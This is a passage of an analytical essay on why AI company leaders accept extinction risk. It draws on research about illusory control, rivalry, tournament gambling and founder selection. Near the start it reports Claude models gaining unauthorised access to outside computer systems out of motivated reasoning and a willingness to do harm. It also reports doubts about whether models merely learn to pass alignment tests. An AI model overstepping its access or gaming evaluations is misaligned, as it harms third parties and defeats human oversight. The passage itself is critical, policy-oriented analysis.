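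Their conclusion implies that a company can be right that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe but wrong about why. If the models are safe mostly because they are weak, that safety will disappear as the company makes them stronger. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have stopped the reviewers from publishing it but removed nothing, and they say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

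Limited capabilities may not provide protection for long. METR had much fuller access when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

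Anthropic has also described failures of control. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company's first search, of about 141,000 records of model activity, found three of the incidents but missed one from January 2026, which the company found only in August while collecting records to share with METR. A search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

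These incidents partly support Amodei. More careful work can prevent configuration errors, and the company eventually found the incident it had missed. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two problems in the models themselves, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in earlier documents about its models but had not managed to remove them.

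Companies don't always use the control they have. AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on models running inside the companies. The cause is a lack of effort more than a lack of knowledge. That fits Amodei's view that choices matter, but it is also evidence that companies don't reliably make the right choices.

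Nobody can yet say how much control a company has over more capable systems. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's goals or just taught it to do well on the tests. Hubinger admits that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, so the claim that good choices can make the risk very small is a forecast about future research.

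### People can also underestimate their control

Most classic experiments on the illusion of control tested people who had no control, so any error in their estimates had to be an overestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore also studied people who did have control. Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes an experiment in which people overestimated their control when it was 0% or 15%, underestimated it when it was 85%, and judged it accurately at 100%. Gino and colleagues concluded that people simply make imperfect estimates of their control. If so, the illusion of control could be one half of a more general tendency to misjudge how much control we have.

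In 2025, Harvard University revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the paper, over findings of research misconduct in other work, which she denies. Her co-author Don Moore reports on the website Many Co-Authors that she handled all the data files for this paper, but that a preregistered direct replication of the second of its three studies largely reproduced the original results. The finding therefore has some support that doesn't depend on her data.

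If it is right, AI leaders could be making both kinds of mistake. They may overestimate their control over how a superintelligence would behave, because they have demonstrated little of it. But they have almost complete control over whether their own companies train and release the next model, and perhaps considerable influence over whether other companies slow down. Yet Altman concluded in 2015 that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and Amodei calls a pause infeasible. Altman and Amodei may be right, since no leader can stop his rivals alone. But a person who overestimates his ability to make a dangerous technology safe and underestimates his ability to hold it back would keep building it, even at the risk of his own life.

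Research on illusory control can't show that Amodei or any other leader is making these mistakes, because nobody knows how controllable the technology will turn out to be. But March and Shapira's finding describes how competent people can take a large risk without thinking of themselves as gamblers, whether or not their confidence is justified.

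## Does competition change how people treat a risk?

A leader who accurately judges how much control he has might still accept a risk he would otherwise refuse, because a rival is close. This is competitive framing, the habit of judging a choice by where it leaves one relative to a rival. It differs from race logic, which is a claim about what rivals will do and may be true. Competitive framing could lead someone to take a bad gamble even when holding back would reduce the risk.

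### Why the player who is behind gambles

Suppose two companies compete for a prize that goes entirely to the one with more points. One leads by 10, and each has one move left. Each can play safe and gain 5 points, or take a gamble with a 30% chance of gaining 20 and a 70% chance of losing 10. The gamble loses a point on average. But if both companies play safe, the one behind is certain to lose. If it gambles while the leader plays safe, it has a 30% chance of winning.

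Whether gambling helps a company win depends on how far behind it is. If the companies were level, gambling against a rival that played safe would cut a company's chance of winning from 50% to 30%. If it were 30 points behind, even a successful gamble would leave it behind.

How much a leader gains by matching a rival's gamble depends on whether the two gambles tend to succeed together. A leader who plays safe against a rival who gambles wins 70% of the time. If he gambles too and the results are independent, he wins 79% of the time, because he loses only when his own gamble fails and his rival's succeeds. If both gambles always succeed or fail together, he is certain to win by gambling.

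Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, analysed a two-person contest and showed that risk-taking should depend heavily on the size of the lead and on how closely the risky results are correlated. Their laboratory participants mostly behaved as the theory predicted. In another experiment, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) found that people who were behind took significantly more risk than the front runners, and took more the further behind they were.

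In a contest with many players, even the leader may have little reason to play safe. The model in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) predicts that everyone takes as much risk as possible at the start, because whoever gets ahead can then protect the lead by playing safe. The more competitors there are, the larger a lead has to be before playing safe becomes worthwhile.

All of this assumes that nothing is worse than losing. In a contest for rank, finishing 100 points behind is no worse than finishing one point behind, so the trailing player has nothing to lose by gambling. But if the failed gamble killed everyone at both companies, the company behind would be choosing between certain second place and a 70% chance of death. Rank-based rewards can therefore explain why AI leaders accept such a danger only if second place seems almost as bad to them as extinction, or if rivalry keeps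 them from thinking about extinction.

### Gambling when it can't help

People in a contest sometimes take risks that don't improve their chance of winning. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, had 192 Norwegian students play 15 rounds of a game. In the four-player version, each player started each round with 100 units and decided how many to bet on a lottery, which paid four times the bet with 20% probability. Whoever had the most units after the draw received 100 kroner, and the others received nothing.

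The best bet is zero, whatever the others do. If the other three all bet something, a player who bets nothing wins whenever all three lose the lottery, which happens 51% of the time. A player who bets more than the others needs to win the lottery, which happens only 20% of the time.

Even so, the average bet was 37 units with four players. It was 18 with two players, and about 50 with four players when the experimenters announced the winner's total after each round. In the first round of that version, 93% of players bet something. They didn't need to overrate their own ability, as in reference group neglect, because the lottery involved no skill. The average bet was almost the same when the lottery paid ten times the bet instead of four times, so players probably weren't confusing a big lottery win with the cash prize.

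News about winners made matters worse partly because players heard a lot about gambles that had succeeded and little about those that had failed. If all four players bet, at least one wins the lottery 59% of the time, and a lottery winner always finishes on top. Players bet more after a winner finished with a high total. AI leaders watch one another under similar conditions. They can easily see when a company releases a powerful model early and prospers, and no catastrophe has yet deterred the others.

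Eriksen and Kvaløy suspect people follow a rule of thumb, "no guts, no glory", but say their experiment can't confirm this. Some players may not have worked out the best strategy. In the two-player game, the share who bet nothing rose from 35% in the first round to 75% in the last. Players also risked none of their own money, so a foolish bet only lowered their chance of winning a small prize.

Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The Effect of Competition on Risk Taking in Contests*, compared contests of two and eight players and varied how strongly a difference in performance affected who won. The effect of the number of players on risk-taking depended on the importance of performance, and vice versa.

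### When the contest becomes personal

People at an auction can bid more than the maximum they chose beforehand, while calm. Ku (2001) calls this auction fever in *Auctions and Auction Fever*. In *Towards a competitive arousal model of decision-making*, Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005) studied it in live and Internet auctions and attributed it to competitive arousal, in which rivalry, time pressure and an audience excite bidders and impair their judgement. In *Auction Fever!*, Adam, Krämer and Müller (2015) took physiological measurements of bidders in two laboratory experiments on time pressure and social competition.

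Economists dispute whether auction fever exists. Some bidders in online auctions pay more than the fixed price listed for the same item on the same page, but they may not have noticed that price. They may also enjoy winning enough to pay extra for it. A bidder can also sensibly raise his limit when others' bids suggest that the item is worth more than he thought.

The counterpart in AI would be a company that sets a limit on acceptable risk in advance and then exceeds it when a competitor catches up. The same doubt would apply, because the company might have learned something in the meantime. Bidders have seconds to respond, while an AI company usually has weeks or months, so excitement has more time to fade.

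Rivalry can last much longer than an auction. The psychologist Gavin Kilduff defines it as wanting to beat a particular opponent more than the prize alone would justify. His research traces rivalry to competitors being similar, being evenly matched, and meeting repeatedly. He found that long-distance runners ran faster when their rivals were in the race, and that people behaved less ethically when they competed against rivals.

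*Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) tested whether rivalry also makes people take more risks. The researchers first used records of 2,048 professional American football games. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one point, which succeeded 98.6% of the time, or attempt a harder play for two points, which succeeded 45.7% of the time, so the options are worth about the same on average. Teams chose the harder play 6.67% of the time against their greatest rivals and 4.86% of the time against others, after allowing for the score, the time left and other differences. The gap was much smaller for a similar decision, whether to risk losing the ball in a bad position (12.96% against 12.10%). Neither pattern was statistically significant until the researchers allowed for differences between teams and seasons.

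They then ran an experiment at the University of Arizona, with 137 students in the final sample. Each student competed for $1 against someone secretly working for the researchers, who wore a hat from either Arizona State, the university's fierce rival, or Colorado. Students turned over cards from a set of 32. Thirty cards were worth 10 points each, and the other two wiped out the round's score. Students facing the supposed Arizona State fan turned over about 20 cards per round, and the others about 17.

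A player who wants the highest average score should stop after 10 cards. With a fair deck, someone who turned over 17 cards would hit a losing card 79% of the time, and someone who turned over 20 would do so 87% of the time. The researchers had rigged most rounds so that losing cards appeared only near the end, which may have made everyone bolder, but both groups played with the same deck. Students facing a rival also had a larger rise in heart rate and reported more interest in achieving gains, while their concern about avoiding losses didn't change. The rise in heart rate and the interest in gains each separately accounted for part of the extra risk.

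This is the best evidence here that an opponent's identity can change how much risk people take, because the prize and the odds were identical in both groups. But the students weren't typical competitors, because To and colleagues invited only those with strong school spirit and a strong dislike of Arizona State. Rivalry also affects performance, and in *When Rivalry Backfires*, Grad, Riedl and Kilduff (2025) used contests among 16,846 programmers to study how skill and the risk of losing status change that effect.

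The AI leaders seem to meet Kilduff's three conditions for rivalry. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI together, Amodei worked there before he co-founded Anthropic, and their companies repeatedly release closely matched products. It would be surprising if they felt no rivalry. But studies of football and card games can't show whether that feeling has changed how they judge a danger to everyone, including themselves.

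### An experimental AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a decision closer to the one AI companies face. They recruited people online and paired them, with each player running a company in a technological race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so the expected length was nine rounds.

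Choosing Unsafe also brought higher immediate earnings. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. At the end, the player with more steps won 100 units, or each won 50 if they tied.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 90% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything.

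In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units with no risk. The table compares this with what two players who always chose Unsafe would earn on average, and shows what people did.

| Maximum risk | Average earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 units | 64% |
| 60% | 27 units | 56% |
| 90% | 7 units | 56% |

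Fernández Domingos and Han committed to comparing the 60% and 90% groups before they collected the data, and they found no difference. They had also planned to test whether people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, predicted how often they chose Unsafe, and it did not. They added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others, so people didn't ignore the danger entirely.

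The positive findings come from exploratory analysis, meaning the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the main results. The analysis covered 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient in the fullest model was about 0.61, or 1.8 times the odds. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time after a rival's Unsafe move.

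This looks like copying or self-defence, but a pair might simply contain two reckless players. In another model, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the coefficient fell to 0.28 and was no longer quite significant (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This was barely significant in one version of the model (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing it again instead rose slightly with the player's lead.

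It is also hard to tell bad judgement from a sensible attempt to win the money. Against a rival who always chose Safe, one Unsafe move in nine rounds was enough to win the race. Even in the 90% group, that move carried only a 10% risk of a setback and raised a player's average earnings from 59 units to 99. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made people more willing to take these risks.

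The largest difference between the experiment and real AI development is that each player's risk was private. Someone who always chose Safe could not suffer a setback, whatever the other player did, whereas no AI leader can protect himself from a rival's superintelligence by being careful. If the risk were shared, people might choose Safe more often, because a risky choice would endanger others, or less often, because caution would no longer protect them. Total bonuses were also capped at £5, and the participants were members of the public with an average age of 28, not executives. Still, the experiment suggests that a rival's last move can matter more than a person's general taste for risk, so leaders' personalities alone may not explain an AI race.

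### What leaders say about winning

Some of the leaders' private messages are openly about competing with Google. In his 2015 email to Musk, Altman also wrote that it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk wrote to the company's leaders that without dramatic changes, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%." In the same email, which OpenAI published in 2024, he regretted that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands.

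These emails show that Altman and Musk were keeping track of who was ahead and thought it mattered. They don't show that concern about rank had replaced concern about the danger for either man. Someone who believed that Google would handle AI badly would have written much the same emails, and would have attached a saviour premium to going first. The emails are also a poor sample of what the leaders wrote, because they became public through a legal dispute in which each party wanted to support its own case.

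Public talk of winning is even weaker evidence, since chief executives use it to motivate staff and attract investors. They can also use competitive language to describe an attempt to reduce the danger, as Amodei does when he speaks of a "Race to the Top" in safety practices.

A leader's feelings about losing to a safer rival would be more revealing. Losing should relieve a leader who cares mainly about the outcome, but it would still bother one who cares mainly about rank. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. But the charter let OpenAI judge whether a rival met that description, and a company that wants to win can easily decide that its rivals aren't safe enough.

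## What kind of person ends up running an AI company?

Rivalry might make almost anyone take more risks, but the people who run AI companies aren't a random sample of humanity. A selection effect is a pattern that comes from who enters, stays in or rises in a group, rather than from changes in its members. Such effects could arise when people decide whether to found a company, when investors choose whom to back, when some companies outlast others, and when employees decide whether to leave. Together they could put people who accept a danger in charge of it, even if nobody changed their mind about how bad it was.

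### When the most optimistic person decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that can arise when any one of several people can launch a project alone, which it calls the unilateralist's curse. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, each has to guess the project's value, and some will guess too high and others too low. A harmful project will be launched if just one person's guess is high enough, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

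One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

A simple model shows how strong the curse can be. Suppose the project's true value is −1, where anything below zero is harmful. Each person estimates this value with a random error, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. That takes an error of more than +1, and the chance of that is about 16%. If *N* people judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.841<sup>*N*</sup>.

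| People who could launch the project | Chance that at least one does | Highest estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −1.00 |
| 5 | 58% | +0.16 |
| 10 | 82% | +0.54 |

Nobody in the model is selfish, and the errors cancel out across the group. The curse arises only because the person with the highest estimate decides for everyone. It is weak when the harm is obvious. If the true value were −3 and the errors were the same size, even a group of ten would launch the project only about 1% of the time. The harm from AI is much less obvious, since estimates of the danger vary so widely.

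A person who understands the curse can correct for it by acting only when his estimate is more than barely positive. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each person should go ahead only if his estimate is above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* discusses how people can also learn from one another's behaviour. Austin might have wondered why nobody else had released rabbits. But someone who founded an AI company in 2023 could see that several others already existed, and might have found this reassuring even though their founders had all been unusually willing to build.

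The model fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that the project has the same value whoever launches it, whereas AI leaders think it matters a lot who builds superintelligence. It also assumes independent errors, but many AI founders have read the same arguments and worked together. If five people all made exactly the same error, the chance that any of them went ahead would be no higher than for one person. And because the model is about whether anyone will act at all, it describes the founding of the first company better than that of the fifth. It could also describe later decisions, such as which company is first to let its AI build a successor without supervision.

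Some people doubt that acting alone is usually harmful. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such acts may have done more good than harm overall, but add that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have deferred to authority so much that the curse was a useful corrective. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up their concession. A good average record is less reassuring when one failure could cause extinction, because no later success could make up for it.

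The curse doesn't show that AI founders are wrong. If the project's true value were +1, at least one of five people would almost certainly launch it, and they would be right to. We would expect founders to be more optimistic than the people who stayed out, whether AI is a good project or a terrible one.

### Why unbiased founders can look overconfident

The same logic applies to a single person choosing between several options. Van den Steen (2004) shows in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* that someone who picks the action he thinks most likely to succeed will tend to pick one whose chances he has overestimated. Rational people with different starting beliefs will therefore be too optimistic about their own choices, and too many of them will expect to outperform others.

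Several leaders could each come to believe their own company is the safest without being vain. Suppose one founder gives method A for making AI safe a 70% chance of working and method B a 40% chance, and a second founder thinks the reverse. Each builds a company around the method he favours, so each believes his own company has a 70% chance of being safe and his rival's has a 40% chance. If both methods really have a 55% chance, each founder overrates his own company by 15 percentage points and underrates his rival's by 15, even though their average estimate for each method is correct.

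This differs from motivated reasoning because, according to *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, people overrate the option they will choose even before they choose it. In its four studies, students and managers didn't allow for this and were too optimistic about what they had picked. A founder's excessive faith in his approach could therefore have formed before he started his company, independently of the money he later made from it.

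Hogarth and Karelaia's *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* applies the idea to starting a business. They simulated people who varied in skill and whose estimates of their own skill were imprecise but, on average, neither too high nor too low. Each person started a business if the expected profit was positive. In one version, 31% of people had enough skill to succeed, and the correlation between estimated and real skill was 0.5. About 11% of people started a business, and 35% of those failed. Of the founders, 83% had overestimated their skill, compared with 46% of the people who stayed out. Even among the successful founders, 74% had.

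Founders can look overconfident even when they come from a timid population. In another version, only 18% of people overestimated their skill, but 81% of those who started a business did.

Some of the evidence that founders are overconfident by temperament is open to question. A 1985 survey found that a third of new owners were certain of success, but it left out everyone who had decided not to start a business. Hogarth and Karelaia also question Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, in which more people entered a contest when skill rather than chance determined the ranking. People with some idea of their own skill can have a good reason to enter a quiz contest that they wouldn't have for entering a lottery.

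Chwolka and Raith (2022), in *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions*, note that founders may know things about their own ventures that researchers don't, so some of their high confidence may be justified. They also point out that even if overconfidence makes people more likely to start a business, most founders need not be overconfident. If 10% of people are overconfident and they are twice as likely as everyone else to start a business, about 18% of founders will be overconfident.

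If a leader thinks his safety work is better than it is, the public faces the same risk whether the error came from vanity or from selection. But the remedy depends on the cause. In Hogarth and Karelaia's simulation, raising the correlation between estimated and real skill from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the failure rate among founders from 35% to 7%. Hogarth and Karelaia expect apparent overconfidence to be especially high when people are very unsure of their own skill, for example after a change in technology. This applies to anyone trying to make a superintelligence safe.

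In their model, about a quarter of the people who stayed out would have succeeded, though nobody notices them. Similarly, some of the people who thought safe superintelligence was too hard for them might have handled it better than the people who tried.

### Do founders love risk?

A simpler theory is that AI companies attract people who enjoy danger. Experiments that pay people according to their choices give this little support.

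In *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty*, Holm, Opper and Nee (2013) compared random samples of 700 chief executives and 200 other people from China's Yangzi delta. Some tasks involved lotteries with known or unknown odds. In others, people chose whether to compete, or whether to let a stranger or a random device divide a sum of money. The chief executives were no more willing than the others to accept the lotteries, but they were more willing to compete and to trust a stranger.

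This fits March and Shapira's finding that managers don't see themselves as gamblers. A person who dislikes lotteries might still enter a contest against other companies. But all of the chief executives had been in business for at least three years and employed at least ten people, so founders who loved risk may have gone bankrupt before anyone could test them. The experiment also can't show whether competitive people start companies or running a company makes people competitive.

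In *Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (2014), Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag tested 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees in the Netherlands. They measured attitudes to risk by offering a choice between an even chance of €300 or nothing and a certain sum ranging from €25 to €250. Entrepreneurs described themselves as more willing to take risks than managers did, but the two groups made similar choices, and both were more willing to take risks than the employees.

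The entrepreneurs did show less loss aversion than both managers and employees. Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In this task, people could accept or refuse an even chance of winning €6 or losing an amount between €1 and €10. Someone who refuses to risk €4 for an even chance at €6 is turning down a bet that would make money on average.

Low loss aversion could make a founder less afraid of what he might lose if AI went wrong. But a willingness to lose a few euros is very weak evidence of how someone would treat the death of everyone he knows. A person with no loss aversion would still refuse a bet whose expected harm was greater than its expected benefit. If AI leaders resemble these entrepreneurs, a taste for danger explains their conduct poorly. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the AI companies are on course to kill everyone, write in *Making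 Sense of the Death Race* that the difference with AI is how much worse failure would be, and that it "isn't that there are especially reckless people at the helm".

### Whom do investors back, and which companies survive?

Most founders need other people's money, and investors may prefer confident people to careful ones. Hogarth and Karelaia describe a 1987 study by Arshad Khan in which venture capitalists gave the most weight to a founder's "desire for success" and no significant weight to his competence in the field. Ventures whose founders had a stronger desire for success tended to do worse. In a later study by Zacharakis and Shepherd, 96% of 51 Silicon Valley venture capitalists overestimated their ability to predict which ventures would succeed.

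These studies are old and cover ordinary start-ups, whereas some early funders of AI companies sought people who shared their fear of extinction. But a founder also had to want to build something. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, people who said in 2015 that the danger was unacceptable mostly got puzzled looks. An alarmed founder with an exciting plan would have been much easier to fund than one who wanted everyone to stop.

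People who take large risks can also be overrepresented among the most successful. Imagine two types of founder whose results follow bell curves. The skilled, careful founder scores 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the reckless one scores 0 on average with a standard deviation of 3. The careful founder usually does better, but has only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of scoring above 5, while the reckless founder has about a 1 in 20 chance. If the two types are equally common, nearly everyone who scores above 5 will be reckless.

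Luck can have a similar effect even if nobody is reckless. In *top performance and strategic opportunities*, Jerker Denrell summarises a 2012 paper he wrote with Chengwei Liu. When early success makes later success easier, the very highest performers may be less skilled on average than those who did moderately well, because an extreme result is a sign of a lucky start. In an article from Warwick Business School, Liu warns that people who imitate top performers are unlikely to match them without luck "unless they take excessive risk or cheat".

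*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) found that long survival can be a misleading sign of skill too. The paper simulated 50 firms, about half of them highly skilled, and repeatedly replaced the worst-performing tenth. When each firm's luck lasted for its whole life and was occasionally extreme, the proportion of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back towards half. Firms that had survived 100 rounds were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. This didn't happen when the firms' luck changed every round.

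AI may be closer to the case where luck lasts, because a company with an early hit can attract more money, staff and computing power. But AI leaders have also had to succeed repeatedly, and their companies have solved problems that defeated everyone else, so luck is unlikely to be the main reason for their success. Their success can't show that they are good at avoiding an AI catastrophe, because no company has yet failed by causing one, so competition hasn't removed the leaders who are bad at preventing it.

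A leader's reputation for foresight calls for similar caution. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, because people who often make bold predictions are more likely to get one right. The best way to avoid being misled is to count all of a person's forecasts, as Todd tried to do for AI leaders as a group, with fairly good results.

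Another, simpler selection effect is that an AI company would soon fall behind the frontier if its leader stopped building more capable models while rivals continued. Frontier companies are therefore led by people who haven't stopped, whatever they believe about the danger.

### How distrust led to new companies

The history of the leading companies suggests a more specific filter. Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Musk had quarrelled with Google's Larry Page over AI replacing humans, and Altman wanted someone other than Google to build advanced AI first. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI with several others in 2015.

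Amodei led research at OpenAI until he and several colleagues left after disagreements, including over how the company should handle safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk also fell out with OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its original mission, and founded xAI in 2023. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes him later explaining that he had been "dragging my feet on AI" but would rather be a participant than a spectator. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, took part in the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023. He left the next year and co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence.

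Besides acting out of distrust, founders wanted independence, money and credit, and some may have cited safety when they left because they disliked their boss. But if distrust played a large part, the people most likely to found a company would have been those who believed both that AI was dangerous and that they could handle it better than the people already building it. They would see a saviour premium in going first. Someone who thought AI was harmless would have had less reason to care who built it, and someone who thought nobody could make it safe would have had no safety reason to start another company.

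*Making Sense of the Death Race* describes the filter differently. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people who truly understood the threat "simply didn't start AI companies", and that the founders were those who had convinced themselves everything would be fine. They say almost all of the leaders had seen the arguments for danger, and that the two of them had spoken to many beforehand, so the filter isn't ignorance. But their claim is hard to test, because they could take the founding of an AI company as proof that the founder hadn't really understood. Amodei's 10–25% estimate is also hard to reconcile with being sure that everything will be fine.

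Bostrom and colleagues raise a problem with letting only the people who could launch a project vote on it. Some people lack the means to launch it only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. If the heads of the AI companies voted on whether to build superintelligence, the vote would exclude everyone who had stayed out of the industry because of the danger.

Each new company also added someone who could take a dangerous step alone. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, going from one decision-maker to five raises the chance of a harmful launch from 16% to 58%. Real AI leaders judge less independently than the model assumes, and a safer company may improve the others' behavior. Still, people who founded companies out of fear of what others would do increased the number of companies the public has to trust.

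### Who leaves, and who is still worried?

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on a similar fear. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he told his colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. According to Bostrom and colleagues, his disclosure triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later joined the Manhattan Project and left after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat, but the project continued.

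People have left AI companies for similar reasons. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, had put his p(doom) between 10% and 90%. He left a few weeks after Kokotajlo and said that safety had taken second place to products. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

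Departures like these could gradually make a company's staff less worried on average. If half of a company's employees were very worried, and 20% of them left each year compared with 10% of the others, the worried share would fall to 36% in five years without new hires. But people who leave over safety don't always leave the industry. Leike joined Anthropic, so his departure made OpenAI's staff less worried on average and Anthropic's more so. Coxon rejected both companies.

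Senior employees at AI companies appear to be more worried than junior ones, which suggests that worried people don't usually leave or miss out on promotion. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, said of AI developers in general that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios. Coxon likewise said that many executives and senior researchers moderate their language in the press but express fear in private. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer.

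Marks gives only his impression, and both he and Coxon worked at a company founded by people who were worried about safety. Senior staff may also know more about unreleased models, or feel freer to speak. But if Marks is even roughly right, AI companies are more likely to filter out people who think the danger is a reason not to build than everyone who takes it seriously. Someone can then rise to the top while becoming more and more afraid of what the company is making.

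## Could the gamble be rational for someone who will die anyway?

A leader who is afraid of what his company is making might still think building it is a good bet for himself, because he will die anyway. If AI cured most diseases and slowed ageing, he would also lose years of life by going without it. He could reach this view without being overconfident or disbelieving his own warnings, as long as he expected a large enough benefit.

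### How much risk is a longer life worth?

Suppose someone has *L*<sub>0</sub> years left without advanced AI. He would have *L*<sub>1</sub> years if it succeeds, but would die at once if it fails. If the chance of failure is *p*, going ahead gives him (1 − *p*) × *L*<sub>1</sub> years on average. That is more than *L*<sub>0</sub> as long as

*p* < 1 − *L*<sub>0</sub>/*L*<sub>1</sub>.

Someone who has 40 years left, expects AI to extend that to 80, and cares only about expected years of life should accept any risk below 50%. Even a 25% risk, the top of Amodei's range, would be worth taking if AI added only about 13 years to the 40. His figure also covers catastrophes that some people would survive, so the risk to his own life may be lower.

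The 50% case is a coin toss between doubling one's remaining life and dying immediately. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects few people would take it. One way to represent their reluctance is to value *L* years at *L*<sup>*a*</sup>, with *a* below 1, so that each extra year counts for less than the one before. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − (*L*<sub>0</sub>/*L*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*a*</sup>. Health economists typically put *a* between 0.65 and 0.85. With Bostrom's middle value of 0.74, the limit falls from 50% to 40%.

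The answer also depends on how long the leader would live without superintelligence. Medicine would keep improving, and AI too weak to threaten humanity might speed it up, so the leader can't count every future cure as a benefit of superintelligence. If this progress alone raised the 40 years to 60, the limit would fall from 50% to 25%.

### Is more wealth worth the risk?

AI might make people much richer as well as healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction for each year that society uses it. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that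 period. If the yearly risk were 2%, society should switch the AI off immediately.

The result changes just as sharply if each doubling of consumption is worth less to people than the last. Economists measure this with γ (gamma), where a higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. When γ = 1, every doubling is worth the same. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4%.

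In Jones's second model, the risk arises only once, when society adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for three kinds of benefit.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

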